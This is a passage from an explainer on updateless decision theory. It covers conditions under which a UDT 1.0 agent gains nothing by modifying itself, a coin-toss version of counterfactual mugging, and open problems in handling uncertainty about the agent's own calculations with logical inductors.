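2. Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to, if it would have given the new response anyway.
3. The agent expects a later choice made by maximising to turn out at least as well as the best response it could name now.
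4. The later action that is best on its own is also best in combination with the agent's best current action.
5. The agent knows that it decides by UDT 1.0, though not which actions it will take.

The first two assumptions imply that forcing a later response is worth no more than the best combination of a current and a later action. The third implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later action to a maximising choice. The last two imply that its later self will make this choice without interference, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

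Demski and colleagues point out that the third assumption is very strong. The agent must know how good its later action will be before it knows what that action is, which is like knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The limit on self-modification is also severe, and the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

### When to act as if one had updated

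None of these theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about the results of computations. *Understanding Trust* calls such an agent's prior terrible and uses another version of the mugging to show what would make a bad prior less harmful. In this version, Omega uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts.

Suppose Omega decides whether to pay by considering only what the agent would do after seeing the practice tosses that actually occurred. The best policy is then to estimate the coin's bias from those tosses and, with Nesov's payoffs, to pay unless the chance of tails is above 100/101. Now suppose Omega instead averages the agent's behavior over every sequence of practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after a sequence with probability e costs the agent at most 100e dollars on average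 and brings in 5,000e, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw.

An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega's own reasoning takes it into account. More generally, it acts as if it had updated on an observation whenever its choice would barely affect how likely the other possible observations are or what it would get after them. An agent that treated its calculations the same way could use most of what it had computed since the beginning, and would need to disregard a result only when it had a reason to.

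Nobody has yet built such an agent. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) listed updatelessness about mathematical facts among the field's open problems. Soto answered that he and Demski were working on it with logical inductors. Demski and colleagues later judged the resulting version of UDT "not a very good one".

One obstacle is that it is unclear what an agent observes when it calculates. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its whole list of market prices as the observation. But an updateless agent needs to know how probable each observation is, and a sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any sentence in today's market, so it has no price to serve as its probability.

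Eisenstat proposed adding probabilities for these long sentences, so that moving from today's prices to tomorrow's amounts to an ordinary Bayesian update. Today's price for a statement must then equal the probability-weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. For example, a statement priced at 60 cents today could have equal chances of being priced at 40 or 80 cents tomorrow.

An agent could also meet this requirement by being certain that no price will ever change, but then it would have considered every actual change impossible. Eisenstat's proposal therefore needs further conditions, and Demski and colleagues suggest two. The expectations of two quantities should add up to the expectation of their sum, and confidence in a general law should carry over to its instances, even very long ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent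 that is uncertain about its own calculations, and that one could then prove that such an agent would leave itself unchanged.
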